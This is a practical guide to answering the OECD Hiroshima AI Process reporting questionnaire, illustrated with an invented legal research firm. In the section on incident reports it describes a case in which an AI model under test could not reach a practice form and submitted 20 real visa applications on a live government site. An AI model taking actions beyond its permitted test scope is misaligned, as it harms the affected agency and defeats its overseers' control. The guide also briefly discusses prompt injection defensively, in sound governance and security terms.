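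Selecting a second role adds almost no work. Every question recommended for deployers is also recommended for application developers, so a company that is both has the same 30 questions as one that is only an application developer. Adding the model developer role brings the total to 31. An organisation therefore has no reason to leave out a role it holds to save time, but if it has several roles, it should state in its written answers which one it is describing.

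The legal research firm is an application developer, and the law firms that use its assistant are deployers. If the research firm's own staff use the assistant to write research notes for clients, it should tick "deployer" as well. It is not a model developer, because giving a model court rulings to search is different from training it.

The case would be harder if the firm trained the supplier's model further on those rulings. The OECD's definition refers to organisations that "design, build, and train" models and does not address a company that only adjusts one. The sensible course would be to answer question 18 for the firm's own training data and explain that the supplier is responsible for the rest.

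### Whether the benefits justify the work

The best-supported benefit of reporting is internal. According to the Tokyo interviews, preparing a report got departments talking to one another, and Bogen and colleagues concluded that reporting can help an organisation clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring its policies together. A firm of 30 people has fewer departments to coordinate, but it may also have less written down, so it could discover for the first time while filling in the form that nobody has the authority to stop a release.

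An organisation can get much of this benefit without filing. The OECD provides a downloadable copy of the questions for coordination, and an organisation can work through it privately before deciding whether to publish.

The external benefits are more speculative. A public report could help customers choose a supplier and agree with it on what each is responsible for. Some small developers in the first round wrote detailed, audit-style reports that cited many standards, apparently to look more mature than their size would suggest. Others included promotional material in their answers.

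To strengthen weak incentives, Bogen and colleagues recommended that governments and large deployers consider favouring organisations with good reports when they award contracts or funding. They were not describing what buyers already did. They also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the first form had filed a report. Those organisations knew the framework unusually well, so lack of awareness can't explain why most had not filed.

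Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, made a more confident case on the OECD's blog in July 2026. She argued that the main obstacles to responsible AI adoption now include regulatory fragmentation as well as technology. Countries define risk and transparency differently, which makes compliance harder, and she thinks companies need a common framework and language. The title of her post calls transparency a competitive advantage.

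Salesforce is an interested party because it sells AI agents to businesses, was one of the first companies to report, and helped shape version 2.0. Its argument is most persuasive for a company that, like Salesforce, operates under many countries' rules. A firm that sells to law firms in one country faces less fragmentation. The OECD also states that taking part does not amount to compliance or equivalence with other frameworks.

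The burdens of reporting are easier to identify, though hard to measure. Bogen and colleagues heard that SMEs may lack the staff and policy knowledge to take part even when they want to. The open format of version 1 made this worse, because companies had to spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. Firms that sell software to businesses that control the data going into it found the questions on training data less relevant. Deployers often did not know about the framework or did not think it was meant for them.

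This evidence predates version 2.0, whose tick boxes and role labels address some of these problems. They don't solve a small firm's lack of staff or help it find out what its supplier does, but the firm can reuse documents prepared for other AI rules.

At least 27 of the organisations that had promised a report by launch day had not filed one by the end of September, though some may simply have been late.

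Publication also has drawbacks. Competitors and customers can read every "no", and an empty box next to "incident response" looks worse in public than in an internal file. A company may also worry that its answers will help attackers. The OECD partly addresses this concern in question 8, which lets an organisation choose how much detail to give about secure testing or describe its approach in general terms.

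For the legal research firm, the decision depends mainly on what it has already written down. Law firms must keep client information confidential, so they probably send it questionnaires about data and security before they buy. If it has answered several, it has much of the material for a report, and a public page to send to new customers may well be worth the extra days of work. The firm might also stand out, since no firm of its size filed in the first round.

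A firm with no written policies should first use the form as a private checklist, then file a report once it has fixed the worst gaps. A report full of vague answers would do little for the firm's reputation, and the firm would have to renew it within a year to stay on the list.

### How and when to file

Organisations must submit through OECD.AI, since the downloadable copy is only for preparation. The process runs roughly as follows:

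1. The organisation circulates the downloadable copy among the people who know the answers and agrees on who will approve the final text.
2. It creates an account. On the version 1 portal, the OECD collected the user's name, professional email address and job title, to authenticate the responses, and then moved on to pages on the organisation and its activity.
3. It selects its roles and, if it wishes, its size.
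4. It fills in the seven sections. The OECD lets users save their work and return to it later.
5. It tests every link, attests that the answers are accurate, and submits.
6. The Secretariat makes its checks and publishes the report.

On 2 October 2026, the OECD published a set of reports, some of which it had received in June. A company that wants to cite its report in a contract bid should therefore allow several months for publication.

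Reports have no closing date, but an organisation that wants to be in the OECD's next analysis should file by 15 January 2027, which is later than the cut-off announced at the launch. If the legal research firm starts in early December with its client questionnaires at hand, it will have about six weeks.

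## Answering the questions on risk, testing and security

In questions 1 to 13, an organisation describes how it finds risks, decides what to release and protects its systems. This part contains eleven of the form's 19 required written answers. Whoever ticks a box should also be able to point to evidence, whether a document, a test result or a colleague who does the work. The examples below again come from the invented legal research firm in Belgium.

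### Defining risks and setting thresholds

Question 1 is about how an organisation classifies AI risks. The organisation can tick boxes for keeping an internal list of risk types, adding safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, following outside frameworks and consulting outsiders.

The best evidence of an internal list of risks is the list itself, with definitions that staff can apply. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as risks from the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which gives testers three abilities to check. The legal research firm's risks are more ordinary. Its list might include invented rulings, summaries that reverse the outcome of a case, leaks of client information and searches that miss recent rulings.

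Organisations can easily tick too many boxes in these questions. Having read the US government's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't mean an organisation follows it, so the organisation should name the parts it uses. The legal research firm should leave the box on thresholds for dangerous capabilities empty if only its model supplier has them.

In 1A, an organisation explains when it would consider a severe risk "unreasonable" without adequate measures. The OECD allows it to do so with a risk threshold, which is a stated level of either capability or harm at which the organisation must add safeguards.

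A capability-based threshold depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed on the version 1 form, describes two such thresholds. Models that score "High" for a dangerous capability "require safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks before they can be deployed". If a model scores "Critical", OpenAI must have such safeguards before developing it further. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has capability thresholds in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

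A harm-based threshold depends on how bad the result would be. The OECD suggests considering its impact, scale and whether anyone could reverse it. If the research assistant invents a ruling and the lawyer notices at once, the lawyer loses a few minutes. If the invented ruling reaches a court filing, the client may lose the case and the lawyer may face discipline, both of which are hard to undo. The firm could set its threshold at any error that a lawyer could not practically notice before filing. To stay below it, the firm might show a link to the original ruling beside every citation.

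Capability thresholds suit companies that train models, because they can test a model before anyone uses it. A firm that builds on another company's model usually knows more about the setting where it is used, so harm is a better basis for its answer. OpenAI used both capability levels and harm. It rated risks by likelihood and impact and sorted them into those it could accept, those it had to reduce and those that required a redesign, escalation or avoidance.

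OpenAI's answer links each level to a consequence, which is what a reader most needs. It doesn't specify who judges whether safeguards are sufficient. An organisation giving a similar answer should name that person or committee in 2A.

A firm without formal thresholds can describe the policies, criteria or procedures it uses to assess severe risks. The legal research firm might write: "We have no formal thresholds. If an error could affect a client's case, our chief executive decides the same day whether to suspend the feature." This is a good answer, and it is safer than inventing a threshold for the form.

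### Testing and the decision to release

Question 2 lists many practices for finding risks, from red teaming to incident reports. For internal red teaming, good evidence would be a dated record of who attacked which version, what they tried and what they found. The OECD defines red teaming in a footnote but does not define "independent", so an organisation that ticks the box for third-party red teaming should explain who the testers were, who paid them and what access they had.

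OpenAI gave this kind of detail in 2025. It reported that more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested successive versions of its GPT-4o model over several months before launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announces an alliance with 18 universities on six continents for outside red teaming.

Organisations must also say whether any national AI safety or security institutes took part. These government bodies test advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, signed voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes in August 2024. Most small firms will answer "no", which is acceptable. The legal research firm should also answer "no", even if an institute has tested its supplier's model. An organisation that answers "yes" can name the institute and the model in the comment box at the end of section 1.

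2A, on the decision to release a model or system, is probably the most revealing question in this part of the form. The OECD asks who has the authority to decide, what evidence they need, what limits apply to the test results, who must sign off, and which safeguards must be in place. A weak answer from the legal research firm might read:

> We test every release thoroughly, in line with industry best practice. Senior management approves a release only when it is satisfied that the product is safe, accurate and compliant.

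A strong answer might read:

> The head of product decides whether to release a new version, and our legal lead must approve it in writing. Before each release, two lawyers check the assistant's answers to 200 research questions. Every ruling it cites must exist, and at least 190 summaries must state the outcome correctly. The questions cover civil and commercial law, so we learn little about how it handles tax or criminal cases. We also try to make the assistant reveal one client's searches to another, and a single success blocks the release. We rely on our supplier's safety tests of the underlying model and have not paid for independent tests of our own product. Three client firms use each new version for two weeks before the others get it, and we can restore the old version within an hour.

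Both answers could describe the same practices at the same firm. The weak one names no person, test or limit, so no result could show that the firm had broken its own rule. A client who read the strong one could ask to see the last set of 200 answers. The admission about independent tests also helps, because a client that needs them knows to ask for them or arrange its own. The strong answer has fewer than 150 words, which a small firm can manage. It should include only limits that the firm applies, because the OECD can remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand list for acting differently from its report.

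Even if none of the 200 test answers cites an invented ruling, the true rate of answers that do could be about 1.5%. After a run with no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If clients ask 10,000 questions a month, up to 150 answers could contain an invented ruling, assuming the test questions resemble the ones clients ask. A firm does not have to publish this calculation, but it should avoid writing that its assistant "does not invent rulings".

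In 2B, an organisation explains how it uses incident reports after release, including those from others, to spot new problems, update its risk assessments and take corrective action. The easiest way to answer well is to follow one report from its arrival to the change it caused.

The report can come from another company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During testing, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

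The legal research firm could learn from this even though its product only searches and summarises. It might check whether its test system can reach a court's electronic filing site and, if so, add the risk to its list and block the connection. Those steps would cover everything the OECD asks for in 2B, while a general statement such as "We monitor industry incidents and learn from them" would cover none of it.

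### Reports from outsiders, standards and collaboration

Question 3 is about exchanging reports of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities with third parties. An organisation that does this marks which groups can use its reporting channels, and whether each group always has access or only when relevant. It then explains how it decides, gives a public address for reports, and describes what it shares and how.

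The legal research firm might give clients a permanent "report an error" button but notify the data protection authority only after certain data breaches. A general contact form is weak evidence unless somebody is responsible for reading the messages. Organisations in the United States should also check any answer from 2025 before reusing it. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the government.

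Outside researchers are an important source of reports, but Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that they lack legal protection and a proper system for passing on what they find. As a result, many report nothing, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes the legal research firm's assistant ignore instructions, the cause may lie in the supplier's model, and every other product built on that model may have the same flaw. The firm should therefore pass such reports on to its supplier, and mention in 3D that it does.

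Question 4 covers rewards and other incentives for disclosing problems. The boxes range from paid "bug bounties" to early access and public recognition. One box is for a disclosure programme with "safe harbor", meaning a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the programme's rules. An organisation should tick it only if its published policy contains that promise. An email address for security reports is not enough. Small firms can adopt the legal wording in Longpre and Appel's proposals instead of drafting their own.

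Organisations should also state what a reward programme covers, since a bounty for software bugs may not cover reports of harmful or false answers. OpenAI's 2025 report listed a bug bounty, a separate form for reporting unexpected model behaviour and a grant programme for cybersecurity research, and linked to the first two. The legal research firm probably has no such programme, so it can tick "not applicable" and write the same in 4A.

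Question 5 separates using international standards from contributing to them. This is an improvement on version 1, where an organisation could answer by covering only one of the two. OpenAI, for example, named eight bodies whose standards or safety work it contributed to, but did not state in that answer which standards it used.

The new list has its own weakness, because the OECD put several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in one box, including ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI. An organisation should give the standard's number in the field for tools, and say whether it has a certificate and which products that certificate covers. A certificate for the head office's computer network proves little about an AI product. Another box is for the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty between governments, so a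 company can apply its principles but cannot join it.

Question 6 covers collaboration on risks that could have "broad and potentially cascading" social and economic effects, not ordinary dealings with customers and suppliers. OpenAI's 2025 answer to a similar question described work with other companies on child safety and with governments on testing. The legal research firm might reasonably choose "not applicable". But if many lawyers used the same assistant, one invented ruling could appear in many filings, and perhaps eventually in a judgment. If the firm discusses that danger with the bar association twice a year, it should tick "ad hoc" for industry bodies and describe the meetings in 6A. Ticking only "relevant employees" would show no collaboration outside the firm.

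### Managing risk from planning to everyday use

In the table in question 7, an organisation enters the practices, tools or measurements it uses at each of six stages. The legal research firm's table could be short:

| Stage | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Plan and design | Written list of ways the assistant could mislead a lawyer |
| Collect and process data | Weekly check that new rulings have arrived from every court |
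| Build, integrate and interpret model | Instructions to cite only rulings in the database, with a link to each |
| Verify and validate | Test of 200 research questions |
| Deploy | Two-week trial with three client firms |
| Operate and monitor | Weekly check of 50 answers by a lawyer, and a log of complaints |

The firm then explains in 7A how these practices work together. Many organisations will be tempted to repeat the table in sentences. In its 2025 answer to the equivalent question, OpenAI described the stages in order, from an initial risk assessment to evaluations that it updates as new kinds of misuse appear. It left out who runs each step and how often.

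A weak answer to 7A from the legal research firm might read:

> We take a holistic approach to risk at every stage of the AI lifecycle. We follow recognised standards, review our policies regularly and escalate issues where appropriate.

A strong one might read:

> We keep one list of risks, and each risk has an owner and a test. If a lawyer finds an invented ruling in her weekly check, she tells the head of engineering the same day and adds the question to our release test. If she finds two in one week, the chief executive decides whether to switch off summaries. The head of product reviews the list every six months, and also when our supplier changes the model, when a client reports a serious error, or before we add another country's courts. The assistant searches and summarises but cannot send messages or file documents, so we have no separate procedure for AI agents.

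The strong answer shows how the firm adds mistakes found in everyday use to the next release test, which makes it less likely to repeat them. It replaces "regularly" with "every six months", and "where appropriate" with a threshold of two invented rulings in a week. It also connects a particular risk to a particular response, a link that organisations easily omit when they describe each practice separately.

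A change to a supplier's model is an especially useful trigger for small firms. The supplier can update the model without the firm changing its own software, so an assistant that passed its tests in May may behave differently in June.

7B covers data quality and fairness. The OECD's examples include auditing datasets and filtering harmful or personal material out of training data. The legal research firm trains no models, but 7B still applies to it because it chooses which rulings its assistant can search. Belgium's courts work in Dutch, French and German. If the database has few German-language rulings, lawyers who work in German will get worse answers. The firm could report how many rulings it holds in each language and test the assistant separately in each. Developers that train models should also look beyond their training data. OpenAI reported in 2025 that most of its effective testing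 and mitigation came after the initial training, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context.

### Secure testing

Question 8 lists 15 measures for testing AI safely, such as isolated test environments, limits on internet access, simulated versions of risky functions and made-up data in place of real records. The organisation can use 8A to name the team responsible.

The visa applications, in which Anthropic's model reached a real website during a test, show why some of these boxes matter. A list of permitted sites would probably have stopped it, and a simulated "submit" function might have too. An organisation that ticks the box for restricting internet access should have a setting or a log that proves the restriction works, because telling the model to stay on the practice site would not be enough.

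OpenAI's 2025 answer was informative without giving attackers much help. The company explained that it used secure environments for unreleased models, sensitive data and certain red-team exercises, and that it restricted access and kept logs. It did not name software or describe how its networks were connected.

Question 11, on cybersecurity, needs the same care. By submitting, an organisation confirms that it has all the necessary internal authorisations, and the OECD makes it responsible for anything it reveals, even by accident. The head of security should therefore read the final text of both answers. If the head of security also wrote them, as may happen in a firm of 30 people, a colleague should check them.

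### Copyright and privacy

Question 9 has two checklists on copyright. The one in 9A covers training data and includes having a copyright policy, avoiding pirate websites, and respecting signals such as robots.txt, a file where a website's owner states which automated visitors may copy its pages. The one in 9B covers outputs and includes restricting or filtering them and giving rights holders a contact.

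A good answer describes steps that somebody has carried out. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it filtered out websites it had identified as hosting pirated content, removed duplicates so that its models were less likely to memorise passages, and trained the models to refuse requests to recite copyrighted material. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) instead answered 15 of the 16 questions on risk and security by referring readers to its Transparency Hub and to a document on one of its models. It answered the other with the "yes" that version 1 required. The information may well have been good, but nobody could judge it from the report. An organisation that links to a longer document should summarise the relevant part in a sentence or two.

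Some boxes in 9A describe a legal position more than a safeguard. An organisation can tick that it prepares data through a "transformative" process, or that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data. Many AI developers argue that training is transformative because it puts works to a new purpose, and non-consumptive because nobody reads or enjoys the works themselves. Many authors and publishers reply that developers copy whole works for profit and build products that compete with those works. US judges have reached different conclusions.

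A lawyer should approve ticking either box, since the organisation would be publishing a legal claim under its own name. Readers should not count the ticks as evidence of care with copyright, because a company could tick both boxes without changing anything it does. European firms have a further reason for caution, because the argument over "transformative" use comes from the US doctrine of fair use, while EU law has specific exceptions for text and data mining.

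The legal research firm does not train a model, so it could choose "not applicable" in 9A. The firm would tell readers more by ticking the box for a copyright policy, if it has one, and explaining where its documents come from. Belgian court rulings are official texts without copyright protection, but a publisher's summaries of them may well be protected. In 9B, the firm might name the person publishers should contact.

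Question 10 covers both privacy and preventing AI systems from revealing confidential data. The boxes cover public information about privacy, security controls such as encryption, privacy settings for customers, and technologies that let an organisation use data while revealing less about individuals. The written answer in 10A matters more, because an organisation can encrypt all its files and still have a chatbot that reveals one customer's confidential data to another.

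In 2025, OpenAI addressed that danger by writing that it filtered out sites that mainly collect personal information, trained its models to reject requests for private information, and ran evaluations to check. The legal research firm has a slightly different problem, because a lawyer's search can itself reveal what a client is planning. It should state how long it keeps searches, whether its supplier keeps them or uses them for training, and how it tests that one law firm's searches can't appear in another's answers. Rulings may also name private individuals, so the firm should explain whether it removes the names.

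### Cybersecurity and duties that a supplier handles

Question 11 has four lists of cybersecurity measures, numbered 11A to 11D, and a written answer in 11E. Each list also has the delegation box, for work that a supplier handles under contract. It refers to "these responsibilities", which suggests that the organisation has handed over everything on the list. That will seldom be true. The legal research firm's duties might divide like this:

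| List | Work the supplier may do | Work the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 11A: policy and assessments | Look for weaknesses in the model and its servers | Assess the assistant, train staff and plan for incidents |
| 11B: technical controls | Encrypt data and guard the data centre | Control its own accounts and watch for misuse |
| 11C: sensitive AI assets | Protect the model weights | Protect client searches, the database and its instructions to the model |
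| 11D: insider risk | Vet and monitor the supplier's staff | Vet and monitor its own staff |

The firm should first read its contract with the supplier, because suppliers often promise to secure their own systems but leave customers responsible for passwords, settings and the data they upload. It should then tick the delegation box together with the measures it carries out itself, and use 11E to explain how responsibilities are divided. A supplier's security certificate is useful evidence of what the supplier does, but it can't show that the contract makes the supplier responsible for a particular duty.

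The delegation box is least convincing in 11D, on insider risk, because no model supplier can stop one of the firm's own employees from copying client searches onto a memory stick. If the firm ticked only that box, a careful client would conclude that it had no measures of its own. The firm would do better to tick confidentiality agreements in 11C and staff training in 11D, if it has them, and leave the other boxes empty.

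The OECD's instructions for question 11 are a little confusing. They let an organisation describe its overall approach under "other" instead of using the lists, but the only "other" boxes are inside the lists. An organisation that prefers a general description should put a short version in each of those boxes. The general instructions also allow several answers only where a question is marked "select all that apply", and the downloadable copy omits those words from 11C and 11D. This is almost certainly an oversight, since a single answer could not describe how an organisation protects sensitive assets.

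### Fixing vulnerabilities and monitoring after release

Question 12 covers what happens after somebody reports a weakness. The boxes cover receiving and investigating the report, developing and testing a fix, looking for similar problems and telling others. A dated record of one vulnerability from start to finish would be good evidence. The form has no field for how quickly an organisation fixes problems, but customers would find that useful, so an organisation with a target should put it under "other".

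Repairs to AI products can differ from ordinary software updates. If a hidden instruction in a document makes the research assistant ignore its rules, the firm can't rewrite its supplier's model, but it can filter out such instructions, limit what the assistant may do and inform the supplier. It should then repeat the attack in different words, because a filter that catches one phrase may miss another.

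Several boxes in question 12 overlap with earlier questions. Question 4 also covers bug bounties, and question 3 also covers sharing reports with outsiders. If an organisation reports a bug bounty in question 12 but not in question 4, readers will doubt both answers. Different people often fill in different parts of the form, so one person should compare these answers before the organisation submits it.

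Question 13, on monitoring after release, names only three practices: monitoring, analysing the root causes of problems, and emergency controls for AI agents. An organisation could tick "conduct post-deployment monitoring" whether it checks every output for signs of misuse or just has someone read complaints once a week. The question does not require a written answer that would show which it does.

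The legal research firm should therefore also tick "other" and describe its monitoring there. It could write that a lawyer checks 50 answers a week, that clients can report an error from any page, and that it only has staff to respond during office hours. The limit on response times would matter to a client preparing an urgent filing on a Sunday.

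## Answering the questions on transparency, governance, labelling and public benefit

Questions 15 to 31 cover what an organisation tells other people about its AI, who is responsible for the AI internally, how the organisation labels what its AI produces, and what it contributes to research and the public. Most start with a yes-or-no choice or a short list of checkboxes. The links and descriptions underneath contain most of the information, so the legal research firm should spend its time on those.

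### Public documentation

In question 15, the OECD asks whether an organisation publishes reports or technical documentation on its systems' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses. A sales brochure that leaves out the limits does not count. For the legal research firm, a single web page could be enough. It might list the courts the assistant covers, the date of the newest ruling, the results of the latest release test, and the kinds of case the firm has barely tested, such as tax. The supplier's model card would not be enough, because it describes the underlying model rather than the assistant.

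Question 15 also covers whether non-technical readers can understand the documents, but a single "yes" covers both points. A company that publishes only a technical paper should answer "yes" and leave the box for plain-language summaries in 15.A empty. The other boxes in 15.A include risk management policies and the results of evaluations and red teaming. An organisation can tick a box that applies to even one of its products, so it should name the product beside each link.

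Some companies give this information only to business customers, in their contracts. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes in its filing guide, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), which is based on version 1 reports, that some organisations that published nothing explained why. On the new form, a company that informs only its business customers should answer "no" to question 15, which concerns public documents. It can use question 19, on other methods of transparency, to describe what those customers receive.

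Question 15.B covers how often the organisation updates its documents. The choices are at or before major releases, on a fixed schedule, or "other". The OECD does not label the list "select all that apply", so an organisation that does both should tick "other" and explain. A yearly update alone would fall short of action 3 of the Code, which calls for a report on every significant new release. A dated list of changes is the best evidence. The legal research firm should also update its page when its supplier changes the model.

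Question 16 covers sharing the results of risk evaluations with outsiders. A useful answer names the recipients and the results they get. The legal research firm could write: "We publish our release test scores, and clients can ask for the 200 questions and answers behind them."

In question 17, an organisation says whether its privacy policies cover personal data, the prompts that users type, and the outputs they receive. Many firms have a website privacy policy that covers cookies and contact forms but not prompts, and they shouldn't rely on it to answer "yes". The legal research firm should link directly to the passage on lawyers' searches.

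### Describing training data

Question 18 is about how an organisation provides information on the sources of its training data, including annotation (labels people add to the data) and enrichment (other information added to it). Organisations can easily answer it without telling readers much, for example by writing "We use publicly available and licensed data", which is true of many models. A better answer would state the main types of source, when collection stopped, whether the developer trains on customers' conversations, and who labelled the data.

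Some developers have good reasons to withhold details, such as confidentiality terms in a licence. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that some organisations in the first round published a summary and gave the details, including those on annotation, only to customers under contract. The ministry suggests that these organisations state who gets the details and why they restrict access. This is sensible because readers can then tell a deliberate restriction from an oversight.

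### Usage statistics and the cost of compliance

Question 20 is new in version 2.0 and reflects one of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The OECD asks whether an organisation publishes statistics, drawn from anonymised and aggregated usage data, that help explain how people are adopting AI and how it affects the economy. Examples include figures by occupation, task, sector or country.

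Such statistics would fill a gap. The OECD relied on web traffic data from Similarweb for an analysis of chatbot use published in June 2026, according to a listing on its *AI Risk & Accountability* page. Traffic data can show who visits a chatbot, but the companies that run chatbots hold the records of what people ask the chatbots to do.

Few small firms will have anything to publish, because data from a small number of users shows little about the economy and is hard to anonymise. If only two of the legal research firm's clients handle shipping disputes, a count of shipping searches could reveal what those clients are working on. The firm should feel free to answer "no".

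The optional field on cost follows question 20. The OECD invites organisations to estimate "the total staff time and annual expenses associated with conducting compliance activities", but in the downloadable copy the sentence breaks off after the words "and include". It is unclear what else the organisation should include, or whether "compliance activities" means this form, all AI rules or something in between. An organisation that answers should therefore separate them. The legal research firm might write:

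> This report took five people 46 hours in total, including 20 hours checking answers with our supplier. We paid no outside advisers. Other work on AI rules takes us about 15 days a year.

Answers like this would help to test the OECD's claim that version 2.0 is simpler, especially for SMEs. The hours spent on each report would show whether small firms spend less time than large ones, and which of them had to pay for help. Forty hours is one person's working week, which is much more noticeable to a firm of five than to a company with a compliance department. Counting questions cannot settle whether the framework is simpler, and report length is not much more useful. In the first round, the medium-sized Japanese company ABEJA filed 10 pages and Amazon filed 23, according to Bogen and colleagues, but page counts do not show how long either report took to prepare.

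Version 1 had no field for completion time, so there is no earlier figure to compare new ones with. Organisations that filed on both forms, such as Fujitsu and Salesforce, could help by estimating how long each took. The data will also leave out firms that gave up halfway, which would make the form look easier than it is.

### Who advises, who decides and who is accountable

In question 21, an organisation ticks the bodies involved in governing AI risk, such as the board, executives, a committee or an independent advisory body. A tick shows only that a body is involved, so an organisation would tick the board whether it can stop a release or just hears about AI once a year.

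The written answer in 21.A therefore matters more. The OECD asks for three kinds of responsibility:

- **Advisory:** a person or body can make recommendations, but others are free to reject them.
- **Decision-making:** a person or body can approve or stop something.
- **Final accountability:** a person or body has to answer for the result, even if somebody else made the decision.

In a small firm, one person may well hold more than one of these roles, and the firm should say so rather than invent a committee for the form.

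Vague answers are common in this area. A UNESCO study found that 40% of companies report oversight of AI by a board or committee, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. But many described their governance in conceptual terms and gave less evidence of how accountability, monitoring and correcting problems work. A weak answer to 21.A from the legal research firm might read:

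> Our leadership team oversees all AI matters, including risk, with input from relevant experts. We update our policies regularly.

A strong one might read:

> Our chief executive is accountable to the board for AI risk. The head of product decides on each release, which also needs our legal lead's written approval. If they disagree, the chief executive decides. Three lawyers from client firms meet us twice a year to advise us, but they cannot block a release. The board reads the incident log every quarter. Nobody outside the company checks these arrangements. We review the policy every January, after any serious incident, and when our supplier changes the model. We last changed it in September, when a client found a summary that reversed the outcome of an appeal. We now test appeals separately.

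The weak answer doesn't make clear whether the "relevant experts" can stop anything, or whether anyone on the leadership team is accountable for a failure. A client who reads the strong answer knows whom to call and what happens if two managers disagree. The change in September is the most persuasive detail because it shows that the policy has affected the product. This answer must also agree with the firm's answer in 2.A on who approves a release.

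Very small firms can be just as specific. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* quotes one micro enterprise, which wrote that it checks each AI tool for "which connectors and tools it can reach".

### Training, incident records and standards

Question 22 is about whether relevant staff receive training in the organisation's governance policies and risk practices. An annual course on passwords and phishing is useful but does not cover AI risk. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the training organisations described in the first round ranged from compulsory yearly courses to "purple team" exercises, in which the people attacking a system work with those defending it. The legal research firm could show each new employee three real errors by the assistant and explain how to report another. In 22.A, the firm should also mention any confidential way for staff to raise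 concerns.

Question 23 concerns written records of how the organisation dealt with reported incidents. Version 1 had questions in the same section on sharing incidents with others, but the OECD now covers that subject in question 3. A good internal record gives the date, what went wrong, who was affected, who decided what to do, what changed, and when the case closed. The ministry's guide stresses that others should be able to check the record later and use it to prevent a repeat.

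An organisation can also use 23.A to set out its escalation thresholds, the points at which an incident must go to senior leaders or outsiders. The legal research firm might write that any invented ruling goes into the log, that one in a court filing goes to the chief executive the same day, and that a leak of client searches goes to the chief executive and the affected client within an hour. The OECD makes this detail optional, but without it a reader cannot tell whether the firm does more than record its incidents.

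Question 24, on sharing research and good practice, is easy to answer for a company that publishes papers. A small firm can answer "no" or mention a talk it has given.

Question 25 covers international standards for governance and largely repeats question 5, on standards for assessing risks. The lists differ slightly. For example, only question 25 includes the OECD AI Principles, and only question 5 includes the EU Code of Practice. According to Digital Watch, 43.6% of companies that cite a governance framework cite an "other" one. This makes the companies harder to compare, so an organisation that ticks "other" should name the standard and the part it follows.

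### Telling users about AI and labelling what it makes

Question 26 is about telling people they are dealing with an AI system. The boxes include text notices, icons, explanations in an FAQ, and notice that an AI agent is acting on someone's behalf. The OECD recommends the question to deployers, although the question refers to systems "developed by your organization". A bank that uses a chatbot bought from another company should describe the notices it shows its customers.

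Question 27 is about recognising AI-generated content after it is created, including when it has been shared outside the system that made it. The table explains the methods listed in 27.A.

| Method | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label ("manifest disclosure") | A notice or icon states that AI made the content | Anyone can crop it out or leave it behind when copying |
| Hidden signal ("latent disclosure") | A watermark makes tiny changes to the content itself, or metadata in the file records its origin | Heavy editing can destroy a watermark, and a screenshot leaves the metadata behind |
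| Detection tool | Software looks for hidden signals | It can miss a damaged signal or flag content that has none |
| C2PA standard | A digitally signed record, called content credentials, shows where a file came from and how people edited it | The signature exposes changes to the record but does not stop anyone from deleting it |

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that writes the standard. With any of these methods, a picture without a mark may still come from an AI system, because someone may have removed the mark or used a system that never added one.

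How well marks survive depends on the method and on what people do to the content. Text is especially difficult. A short summary offers little room for a hidden pattern, and rewording weakens the pattern further. In 27.D, the OECD says that an organisation "may" state whether it has tested its marks against removal or tampering, so a company can answer "yes" to question 27 and never address the point. A company that generates images could give a much better answer:

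> Every image carries C2PA credentials and a watermark. In May we edited 1,000 images in several ways. Our detector found the watermark in 96% of the compressed copies but only 61% of the heavily cropped ones. No screenshot kept its credentials. The detector also wrongly flagged 3 of 1,000 ordinary photographs.

The legal research firm has a simpler task. It can put a visible label above each summary and add the words "AI summary: check against the ruling" to any text a lawyer copies. The firm should admit that a lawyer can delete those words. It should tick only the box for visible labels, unless it knows its supplier adds a hidden signal that survives in the assistant's output.

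Questions 27.B and 27.C, on provenance standards and research, are only for organisations that use labelling or watermarking. A university that studies watermarks but does not use them can report its work under "information integrity" in question 28.

### Research and public benefit

Questions 28 to 31, on research and public benefit, are the easiest to answer with advertising. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, includes an imaginary car dealer who insists that a car is very cheap to run but can't give any figures. Many answers to these questions could likewise make claims without figures to support them.

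In question 28, an organisation ticks the areas in which it supports research, such as safety, security and explainability. Almost any AI company could tick "safety", so a reader learns more from 28.A if the organisation names a paper, dataset or free tool and states whether others can get it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also suggests explaining how the research changed the organisation's own testing or rules. The ministry found that smaller organisations tended to study risks in a particular use or sector, which can be more useful to their customers than general research. If the legal research firm had studied how often its assistant confuses two courts with similar names, the study would be worth reporting.

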